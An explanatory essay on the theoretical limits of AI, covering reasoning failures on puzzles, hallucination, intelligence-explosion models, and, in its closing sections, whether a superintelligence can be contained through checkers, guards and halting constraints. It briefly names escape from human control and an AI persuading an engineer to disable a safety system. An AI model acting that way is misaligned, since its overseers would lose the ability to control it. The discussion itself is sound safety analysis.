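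"Exactly P" means that for each problem in P, some setting of the weights solves it. Training may not find those weights, and the answer may take many tokens. With t tokens, where t is at least the input length n, a transformer can do the work of at most about t² Turing machine steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. A problem that needs n⁶ steps therefore needs at least about n³ tokens, which is a billion when n is 1,000. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial number of tokens is enough for every instance of 3-SAT.

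### Loops and tools

Some researchers let a transformer pass its lists of numbers through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a transformer can solve more problems with about log n repetitions than with about log n written tokens. The cup puzzle suggests this is because each repetition can combine all the pairs of swaps at once, while a chain of thought grows by one token at a time.

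Tools make a larger difference. If a model can write a program and run it on an ordinary computer, the two together can compute whatever the computer can. The model needs only enough tokens to write the program, however long the program runs. Even a simple memory tool can help. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) gave one to recurrent models, which otherwise must compress everything they read into a fixed-size memory. After training on small networks of logical operations, the models could evaluate networks with 1,000 nodes.

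### The Tower of Hanoi experiments

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that models trained to reason at length fail abruptly when puzzles get longer. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on four puzzles of adjustable size, ran most tests 25 times at each size, and checked every move with a simulator. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens, and none of the models could use tools.

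The best-known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of n disks stands on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, we first move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then move the largest disk, then move the other n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the minimum is 2ⁿ − 1.

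Claude solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy fell to about zero for larger stacks. They also used fewer reasoning tokens on the hardest puzzles, although they were mostly well below their token limits. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models may have reached a fundamental barrier to general reasoning.

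*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, objected that the test did not distinguish a failure to reason from an answer too long to write out. Writing one move takes about ten tokens, so the answer for 13 disks does not fit into 64,000 tokens. Some models stopped early and said they were keeping the answer short. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. He also noticed that some of Apple's instances of another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river, had no solution.

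The next table shows how quickly the answer grows and how likely a player is to make no mistakes if each move has an independent 99% or 99.9% chance of being right.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | No mistakes at 99% | No mistakes at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 0 | 2% |

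The token limit cannot explain failures at eight disks, as Lawsen accepts. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move usually came early, around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks. They also removed the stacks of more than 12 disks and the impossible river crossings, but the failures remained. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested the same explanation by having Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the puzzle in stages, so that each answer was short. The Decoder reports that the model still struggled badly with larger puzzles.

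But a sudden drop in accuracy doesn't show that reasoning has collapsed either. In the table, a player who is equally reliable on every move goes from usually succeeding to almost always failing when a few disks are added. Making the player ten times more reliable only delays the drop by about three disks, because three more disks require about eight times as many moves.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that real errors don't follow this simple calculation, because they aren't independent. In their model, small inaccuracies in attention add up over the length c of a task, and the answer is wrong once their total passes a threshold. If there are two main directions in which the total can go wrong, the accuracy is

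1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where r measures the noise. If the accuracy is 98% at some length, then doubling the length reduces it to 63%, and doubling it twice more reduces it to 22% and then 6%. The general formula fitted most of their results on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, from about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1. It failed completely on one of their examples.

I think the evidence favours accumulated errors as the explanation for models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi. The TC⁰ limit isn't the obstacle, because each move is easy to work out from its number. Move 12, for instance, is 1100 in binary, and the two zeros at the end mean that the third-smallest disk moves. Each disk always goes round the pegs in the same direction. Models also have the method, since they can write a program that solves the puzzle. But they can't reliably write out hundreds of moves in a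 row themselves, which is still a weakness in a system that has to work without tools.

Engineers can reduce this weakness. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that split the twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle into very small steps and completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. To have even a 50% chance of doing so, a system must average fewer than about seven errors per ten million moves.

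More recent models have the same problem when they work alone. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. Accuracy again fell abruptly once the puzzles passed a certain size, often by more than half. The formula behind the table above, which also appears in their paper, predicts a sharp drop for any solver that makes occasional mistakes. The researchers nevertheless take the drop as a sign that the models rely on fragile heuristics, because they expect genuine reasoning to get worse gradually. All six models date from 2025, so the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

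### Are hallucinations inevitable?

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli claim to prove in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that no computable model can avoid it. They represent the truth as a computable function f that assigns the right output to every input, and count any other output as a hallucination.

The argument uses diagonalisation, the method used to prove that the halting problem is undecidable. Training produces a sequence of models h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. We can list all possible inputs and define f so that its output on the first input differs from h₁'s, its output on the second differs from the outputs of h₁ and h₂, and so on. Each model then gives wrong outputs on infinitely many inputs. The function f is computable because we can run the models to find which outputs to avoid.

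The theorem is correct, but it implies little about everyday questions. It shows that for every such sequence of models there is some truth f that they get wrong, and the proof constructs f to contradict their outputs. The answer to a question like "What is the capital of France?" doesn't depend on what a model outputs. The theorem also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever f gives a different answer. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the theorem that models will always need outside help, such as databases or human checking. But a database is also computable, so any reason the theorem gives to distrust a model applies equally to a model combined with a database.

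Even when a model must be wrong on infinitely many inputs, people may almost never enter them. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that the probability of a hallucination can be made very small. The probabilities of all possible inputs add up to 1, so some finite list of inputs accounts for nearly all of the total, say 99.9999%. In principle, a model could store the right answer for every input on that list.

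*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) explains more ordinary errors by showing that standard training would lead to errors even if the training text contained none. A model trained to imitate text has to spread its probability over plausible statements, so it can avoid false ones only if it can tell them from true ones. Some facts, such as a person's birthday, follow no pattern. If a birthday appears only once or never in the training text, the model has little basis for preferring the right date to the other 364.

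Kalai and colleagues' result applies to models that try to answer, but a model can also decline. A program that answers only the questions in a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates in their sense, though it isn't very useful. They attribute much of the remaining guessing to how people test models. If a right answer gets one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" gets none, guessing always raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises it only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Their result is more relevant to users than Xu and colleagues', because it concerns facts that people ask about and suggests a way to reduce the errors.

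### Can a machine learn human behaviour?

The results on TC⁰ and P show what a transformer could compute with the right weights. Finding those weights is a separate problem that is hard in the worst case, even for tiny networks. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether a network of three units can fit a set of examples perfectly is NP-complete. Engineers can still train far larger networks because they need only a good fit, and their data usually has a lot of structure.

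In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued that learning human-like behaviour is still intractable. They imagine an engineer who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. The data are pairs of a situation and a suitable human response, drawn from some probability distribution D. The engineer has to find a program of length at most K whose responses are suitable noticeably more often than chance. This is a very low standard for "human-like", which makes the claim that nobody can meet it stronger.

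The proof is a reduction from another problem about samples. In that problem, either some program of length at most K always responds suitably, or no program of that length does noticeably better than chance, and we have to decide which. Earlier work had shown that this problem is NP-hard, if reductions may use random choices. The rest of the argument is short:

1. Suppose the engineer has a method that always finds a suitable program in polynomial time whenever one exists.
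2. Run it on samples from D, then test the program it finds on new samples.
3. If a perfect program exists, the new one must beat chance. If no short program beats chance, the new one cannot either.
4. The test therefore shows which case is true, so the method would give a fast randomized algorithm for every problem in NP.

Most theorists think no such algorithm exists. Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that nobody will build human-like AI by machine learning in the foreseeable future, and that systems which seem human-like are at best "decoys".

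Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts that the problem in van Rooij and colleagues' proof is hard but denies that it is the one engineers face. Their introduction discusses a distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof D can be any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time. The theorem therefore shows that no method can learn every such distribution, which leaves open whether some method can learn the human one.

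Encryption provides a distribution that nobody should expect to learn. Suppose each situation is a random message encrypted with a bank's RSA key, and the right response is the last binary digit of the original message. Anyone can produce examples, because the encryption key is public, and a short program that contains the private key always responds correctly. But cryptographers have proved that guessing this digit noticeably better than chance is as hard as decrypting the whole message, so a method that learned to do it would break RSA. People don't respond to one another in this way, and couldn't without the private key.

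Nobody has shown that human behaviour is an easy case, and its patterns may be as well hidden as those in the hard cases. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like behaviour can be learned. But the theorem was supposed to show that learning it is impossible, so its defenders have to show that the human distribution is one of the hard ones. Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof in this way. The proof would need an exact definition of "human-like", and it would have to account for each learning method finding some patterns more easily than others.

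The whole argument therefore depends on the step from "every distribution" to "human behaviour", which van Rooij and colleagues do not prove. Existing models are also evidence against that step, because they predict what people write far better than chance. Their success suggests that human behaviour, unlike the last digit of an encrypted message, has patterns a machine can learn. It does not refute the theorem, which concerns how the work grows as situations get longer.

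## Do these limits rule out superintelligence or an intelligence explosion?

In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. He called this an "intelligence explosion". The limits of computation apply to every machine, but no theorem places them near human ability. They therefore do not rule out superintelligence, though some writers think they prevent an intelligence explosion. Whether an explosion could happen depends on how quickly AI research gets harder, compared with how much more research better AI systems can do.

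### Does each improvement take more work than the last?

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, argued that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. His main example is computational chemistry. A dollar now buys trillions of times as much computation as it did when the field began in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still difficult. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take about N² steps for a molecule of size N.

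Naam thinks that designing minds is probably similar. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work, and that a mind of intelligence 2 can do 2 units of work in the time available. It can then design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.4, which is only about 70% as intelligent as its designer. Naam wrote that this is "not escape velocity". As Gwern points out, this model can't be literally true, because a program could copy itself and get an equally intelligent successor with almost no work.

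Naam's follow-up post avoids this problem by assuming that a mind of intelligence 1 can design one of intelligence 2. If the difficulty is N², that design takes 4 units of work. Suppose every generation has the same amount of time, so a mind of intelligence N does 4N units. It can then design a mind of intelligence 2√N. The generations after the first have intelligence 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 and so on, and never reach 4. If the difficulty is eᴺ, where e is about 2.72, the same calculation levels off at about 3.1. Intelligence keeps doubling only if the difficulty grows no faster than N.

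In this calculation, every generation starts its research from nothing. Real researchers build on earlier work. If each generation does the same, intelligence can grow without limit even with N² difficulty, though not explosively.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad gives evidence that research gets harder over time, and compares it to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by the end of that period, keeping up the pace took about eighteen times as much research effort. AI systems doing research could avoid some causes of this decline, such as the years that people spend learning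 what others already know. But Thorstad thinks the remaining ideas would be harder for any researcher to find.

He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists the AI researcher François Chollet among the critics who expect such constraints to prevent a rapid escape from human control.

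Thorstad disputes how fast machine intelligence would grow. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks claims like this need extraordinary evidence, because fast growth usually slows down. A 1960 model fitted to past population growth predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but it is now a little over 8 billion. Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and his case against an explosion doesn't rule out their slowly becoming superintelligent.

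### Are hard problems a limit on every mind?

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, noted that some mathematical problems are so complicated that they will always be difficult or impossible for computers. He concluded that people who work at the boundary of what computers can solve will always have work, and that much else will also remain impossible to automate. But his examples of AI success, chess and Go, weaken his argument. When generalized to boards of arbitrary size, both games are provably at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, yet computers beat every human on the standard boards.

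The engineer Keith Adams, who helped to start Facebook's AI laboratory, argues more generally in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that AI systems face hard problems just as people do. He objects that people who fear superintelligence assume it has godlike powers of computation and ask only how it would act on the physical world. Hardness, unlike "intelligence", has an agreed mathematical definition, so mathematicians can prove theorems about it, and those theorems apply to every possible method, however intelligent the system using it. He suggests that engineers who want to contain an AI system should build the barriers out of hard problems, as cryptographers do.

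Adams is right that no algorithm, however clever, can beat a proved lower bound. But most of the barriers he has in mind depend on conjectures, and in October 2026 AI systems reportedly refuted one of these, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The conjecture that P ≠ NP has not been refuted. A larger problem with his argument is that humans face the same hard problems and have still transformed the planet, so facing them doesn't guarantee that a system is harmless.

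Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, applies a similar idea to goals. The possible outcomes of an action multiply so quickly that no physical computer could evaluate them all. He concludes that no AI system could compute a realistic measure of how good each outcome is, so the usual scenarios in which an AI system seeks power to maximise such a measure fail. But a system can pursue a goal without evaluating every outcome. A chess program, for example, plays to win while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible games.

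### Testing the argument step by step

Gwern combines these appeals to complexity into one argument:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve belong to hard classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Agents can solve tasks in these classes only when the inputs are small.
3. The best agent can therefore handle inputs only slightly larger than other agents can.
4. Handling slightly larger inputs brings only slightly greater rewards.
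5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI system that becomes the best agent will have only small long-term effects.
7. If each AI system has only small effects, all of them together have a small effect.
8. So AI as a whole will have only small long-term effects.

He accepts that the conclusion follows but thinks that every premise from 1 to 5 is doubtful or false.

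Premises 1 and 2 wrongly equate the worst case with the cases people meet in practice, which SAT solvers and route planners often handle well. By 2007, for example, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. But the premises may hold for some tasks, such as breaking a well-chosen encryption key with an ordinary computer.

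Premise 3 leaves out constant factors and extra resources. It is roughly right for brute-force search, where a millionfold speed-up lets a computer handle only about 20 more variables, but wrong for tasks whose difficulty grows more slowly. A successful agent can also obtain more computers, whereas Naam assumes a fixed amount of computation for each generation.

Even a small gain in ability can bring a large reward, contrary to premise 4. Gwern gives an example from 2016, when the best chess program had a rating of 3358 and Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882. Under the standard formula, the program's expected score per game is

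1 / (1 + 10^(−476/400)) ≈ 0.94,

where 476 is the difference between the ratings. If we ignore draws and treat this as the chance of winning each game, the program wins 99.8% of five-game matches. A shipping company that cuts its costs by 1% or 2% may gain a decisive advantage if its whole profit margin is only a few per cent.

Premise 5 does not account for compounding. An investor who earns 8% a year has 47 times the original sum after 50 years, while one who earns 7% has 29 times as much. But some advantages don't compound, such as a slightly better weather forecast today, which doesn't make tomorrow's easier. Gwern's examples come mostly from competition and investment, where small differences matter most, so they show only that premises 4 and 5 are sometimes false.

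Premise 7 is also weak, because many small effects can add up to a large one. Software is easy to copy, and a world with billions of human-level AI systems would be very different from ours even if none of them could solve a harder problem than a person can. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computation grows about tenfold a year, counting better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms. If that continued for a decade, developers could run ten billion copies of a system for each one they can run today.

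Gwern also compares cat and human brains. A cat has about 760 million neurons and a human has 86 billion, or 113 times as many. Each extra neuron probably adds less than the one before, yet humans went to the Moon and drove many other species to extinction. Diminishing returns can therefore coexist with very large consequences, though this comparison doesn't show that a further hundredfold increase would have similar effects.

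### How far above people is the limit?

Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, notes that P ≠ NP would limit all classical computers and plausibly human brains too, so it would not distinguish people from machines. To defeat humanity, he writes, robots would only need better imperfect heuristics than the ones people got from evolution, not the ability to solve every NP problem in polynomial time. Conversely, a proof that P = NP would not guarantee that machines surpass people.

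Proving that intelligence has a ceiling just above human level would require a different kind of theorem, one about the best heuristic for the tasks that matter in practice. Nobody has proved anything like it. The best-known formal upper limit on intelligence, a hypothetical agent called AIXI, is much higher. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined it as the best possible learner and planner.

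AIXI interacts with an unknown world. At each step it chooses an action, then receives an observation and a reward. It works as follows:

1. It treats every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards as a hypothesis about the world.
2. It gives a program of length L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight.
3. It discards the programs that do not fit what it has observed.
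4. It chooses the action that leads to the highest expected total reward, averaged over the remaining programs by weight and assuming that it will also choose its later actions in this way.

Suppose AIXI can press a left or a right button, and the left one has given a reward ten times in a row. A 20-bit program might express the hypothesis that the left button always gives a reward, and a 30-bit program the hypothesis that the left button gives ten rewards and only the right one gives them after that. Both fit the evidence, but the shorter program has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much weight, so AIXI presses the left button again. If AIXI then gets no reward, it discards the shorter program, and the longer one becomes more likely.

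Hutter and Shane Legg used the same weights to define a universal measure of intelligence. An agent's score is

the sum over all computable worlds μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ),

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces the world μ, and V(μ) is the agent's expected total reward there. By definition, AIXI has the highest possible score. It does not do best in every single world, because an agent designed for one world can do better there.

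No computer can run AIXI. To check whether a program fits its observations, AIXI needs the program's output, and some programs run forever without producing the next output. Identifying all of those would mean solving the halting problem. A computable version could stop each program after a fixed number of steps, but if it tries every program up to some length, each extra bit doubles the work. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, about the length of a dozen letters of text. More computation improves such versions, but it has to grow very quickly to produce even steady gains in intelligence.

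AIXI's hypotheses also cannot include a world that contains another AIXI, because it considers only computable worlds and is not computable itself. Average performance over all computable worlds may not be the right measure for a machine that has to work in ours. So AIXI is an upper limit on intelligence under one definition, and it gives little idea of how close a practical machine could come to that limit.

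Genewein and colleagues, several of whom helped to develop this theory, think it unlikely that AI would level off at or near human level. They count a system as superintelligent only if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. They list complexity theory and the halting problem among the limits that even such a system must obey. But they add that complexity limits often concern the worst case, and that good approximate answers frequently take far less computation. They conclude that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

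### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

Finding proofs is hard in general. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary mathematical statement has a proof, and if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always decide whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length. But in November 2026, a mathematician and an AI system produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

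The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann used to study prime numbers. It implies that a smooth formula predicts the number of primes below x with an error of at most about √x × ln x. For example, the formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, and the actual number is 78,498.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November. He writes in his announcement that he found it with Claude and that both contributed ideas. He was trying to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and identified the right place to apply them. Near the end, however, Claude "far outpaced" him and used mathematics he had not mastered. His timeline runs from 6 October to mid-November. The case is therefore evidence of what a specialist and an AI system can do together, but not of what the system would have done alone.

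The proof appeared only in Lean and ran to about 17 million lines. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof are correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard Lean version of the hypothesis, which experts had already examined. Several independently written programs also checked the proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, published a version with about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that six proof checkers accepted it.

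Human understanding is much less advanced. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, wrote a 265-page guide with AI help, but the 22 November draft still assumes thirteen steps without proof. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an unpublished version in ordinary language has 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge's earlier figure of 250,000 was a joke. Others have written explanations of more than a thousand pages, also largely with AI, but nobody had completed a full independent human review by the start of December, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* ("Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis shortened by 99.6%"). On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page account of the central argument, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann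 spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) ("The Riemann Hypothesis explained to humans").

In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute says the proof has been found and formally verified, but expects that people will have to work hard to understand it rigorously. The institute has not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

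Brute force could not have found this proof. If the short version has 40 characters per line and each could be any of 100 symbols, there are about 10 to the power of 6 million texts of that length. Alpöge and Claude succeeded because they could recognise promising ideas and ignore nearly everything else. So although proof search is hard in general, even a famously difficult instance could be solved. Experts also misjudged what AI could do. According to the newsletter thezvi, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested only 35 days earlier that a proof might come in 2050, and forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected one in 2035.

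One success is weak evidence of how often such methods fail, because we don't know how many other problems Claude tried and didn't solve. It also doesn't make proof search easy in general. Many true statements may have no proof short enough for anyone to find.

The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further and expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything that people can definitively test, including making better AI. This is partly plausible, since developers can measure whether a change lets a model train faster or score higher. But Lean can definitively check every step of a proof, while an experiment in AI research can take weeks on expensive hardware and give an ambiguous result. A theorem also has to be proved only once, whereas an intelligence explosion would require a long series of improvements, each of which speeds up the search for the next. We can't tell from the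 Riemann Hypothesis proof whether those improvements would become harder too quickly for the explosion to continue.

### What decides whether there is an explosion?

We can express the disagreement with two equations. Let A be the speed at which AI systems do AI research on a fixed set of computers, and let C be the total research done so far. Both equal 1 today. Suppose that at today's speed it would take two years to double C. With time in years, the model is:

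- A = Cʳ
- dC/dt = A/2

The first equation describes how much AI research speeds up as research accumulates. If r is 1, doubling the total research doubles the speed, and if r is ½, quadrupling the total doubles it. In the second equation, faster systems add to the total more quickly. The table shows A for three values of r.

| Years from now | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
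| 2 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.5 | 64 |
| 3.8 | 1.95 | 6.7 | 8,000 |

When r is 1.5, A becomes infinite after four years, so the model must fail before then. When r is 1, A grows exponentially. When r is 0.5, A rises by the same amount every year and takes 36 years to reach 10. This is Naam's N² difficulty, since A = C^½ means C = A². A has no ceiling in this case because research now accumulates, but it doesn't explode either. Machines could still become superintelligent, only more slowly.

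*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds the same threshold in a more detailed model. Each 1% increase in total research changes the technology's growth rate by about (r − 1)%, so growth accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Returns diminish in Thorstad's sense in both cases, because improving by the same percentage always takes more research than before, but growth still accelerates if research speeds up enough to make up for that.

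Thorstad's evidence about chips illustrates the difference. Between 1971 and 2014, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. If total research grew at the same rate, r for chip capacity was about 5, far above the threshold, even though research productivity was falling steeply. Falling research productivity is therefore not enough to rule out an explosion. Chips were not necessarily close to one, however, since a chip with twice the capacity does not do twice as much chip research.

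For AI software the evidence is less clear. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. To calculate r, we also need to know how fast research inputs grew, and r can be above or below the threshold depending on which input we count. If the main input is computation for experiments, and this grew fourfold a year like the largest training runs, r is about 0.8. If the main input is researchers' work, and this grew by, say, 50% a year, r is about 2.7.

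The second equation is also uncertain, because it assumes that research speeds up as much as the AI systems do. If a tenth of research time today goes to experiments that nobody can speed up, research can never go more than ten times faster than it does now. The explosion then does not happen, even when r is 1.5. Research could still make up to a decade of progress, at today's pace, each year.

Complexity theory does not determine r. P ≠ NP is a claim about the hardest instances of certain problems, while r depends on the typical difficulty of whatever improvements researchers look for next. Lower bounds suggest that r must eventually fall. For example, if OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication is right, there is a limit to how much researchers can reduce the number of multiplications in that operation. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect growth in any finite system to flatten out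 long before it becomes infinite, but say nobody knows where this would happen for AI research.

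## Can anyone prove in advance what a more intelligent machine will do?

No algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved this in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) and concluded that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible. The proof is correct, but there are still several ways to guarantee how a particular machine will behave. These are hard to use on large neural networks because nobody can define harm precisely enough and checking even simple properties takes a lot of computation.

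### The harming problem

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. To contain the machine, a control program would have to stop R whenever running it on D would harm people, and let it run otherwise. The control program would therefore have to solve what they call the harming problem, which is to decide, for any R and D, whether running R on D would harm people.

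They show that this problem is undecidable by a reduction from the halting problem:

1. Suppose a program called Harm always solves the harming problem correctly.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then carries out some fixed action that harms people.
3. Running T on I harms nobody, because T only computes and has no contact with the outside world. So HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops on I.
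4. We could therefore use Harm to find out whether any program stops on any input, which no algorithm can do.

This proof covers all programs, but a superintelligence is a single program. To extend the proof to that case, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can simulate every Turing machine on every input, and that its language includes an instruction that harms people. Even for one fixed superintelligence R, some inputs will then amount to "run Turing machine T, then do harm", and no algorithm can correctly determine for all of them whether R will cause harm.

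The argument depends heavily on this assumption. A machine that can simulate any program doesn't have to carry out every action in the program. A web browser can run any program on a web page, but it doesn't let the program delete the user's files. It doesn't need to predict whether the program will try to delete them, because it blocks any attempt. A guard like this would handle HaltHarm perfectly, since it could let T run indefinitely and block only the harmful action at the end. But the guard has to recognise the harmful action. Deleting a file is a definite operation, while an email that persuades an engineer to switch off a safety system looks much like any other email.

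Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that we may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived, because Rice's theorem makes the property "display superintelligence" undecidable. They state the theorem for any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, but it covers only properties of the function that a program computes. Superintelligence is probably not one of these, because speed matters. A program that answers every question correctly after a billion years computes the same function as one that gives the same answers in a second. If superintelligence is defined as passing a fixed list of tests within a time limit, we can run a program to find out whether it passes.

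### What the theorem leaves open

Although the harming problem is undecidable, it may still be possible to prove that a particular program is harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard such questions are, and mention about 40 five-state machines for which nobody had been able to tell whether they halt. Volunteers have since found the answer for all of them without a general method.

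A checker can also avoid mistakes by sometimes answering "unknown". If operators run only the programs it declares harmless, no harmful program runs, though they will also reject some harmless ones. Such a checker doesn't need the small error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues write we would have to accept even in the best case. A checker that always answers "unknown" is never wrong but useless, so a checker's value depends on how often it gives a definite answer about programs that people want to run.

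Designers can make definite answers more likely by using only programs that are easy to check. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such methods work only for highly restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling. They think a machine that helps with epidemics, poverty or climate change needs an unrestricted programming language and must take the state of the world as input. Their argument gives reason to expect that restrictions would make a machine less useful, but it doesn't prove it.

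*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI system will be unpredictable. But the theorems show only that some programs are unpredictable, and people can write predictable programs even in a powerful language.

### Machines that halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can check an arbitrary AI system, but they propose building systems that are safe by design. Developers would start with components that provably have some property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. For example, a network that estimates the probability that a photograph shows a cat might output 1.3. If its last step replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0, the output is always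 a valid probability, whatever the rest of the network does.

The same idea works for any property that a program can check. Melo and colleagues assume a judge function J(i, o), which returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i. If J returns "false", the system returns a fixed, approved output instead. This guarantees that every output passes the judge function, even if nobody understands the model.

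The filter works only if the model finishes, because the judge cannot examine an output that never arrives. A neural network that computes one output always finishes, since it performs a fixed number of operations. In principle we could check it on every input, but this is impractical because even 125 characters of text take up 1,000 bits, which allows about 10³⁰¹ possible inputs. But an AI agent calls its model repeatedly and might never stop. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps, or a reward that falls as time passes. The counter is more reliable, because the reward works only if the agent acts to maximise it.

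A machine that halts is not necessarily aligned with human values. A limit on the number of steps restricts the machine's computation but not its effects. An agent that stops after ten steps may already have sent instructions that people or other machines will follow for years.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that checking one finite system is decidable but can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE. He also applies Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves, showing that for many kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next version will keep a safety property. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

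That conclusion goes too far. Suppose a program prints a number, each self-modification raises that number by one, and the safety rule is that the program must not print 7. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether the next version will obey the rule, because that depends on what the program prints. But a program that prints 8 will go on to print 9, 10, 11 and so on, so we can prove that it will always obey the rule, even though its behaviour keeps changing.

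### How large a network can people verify?

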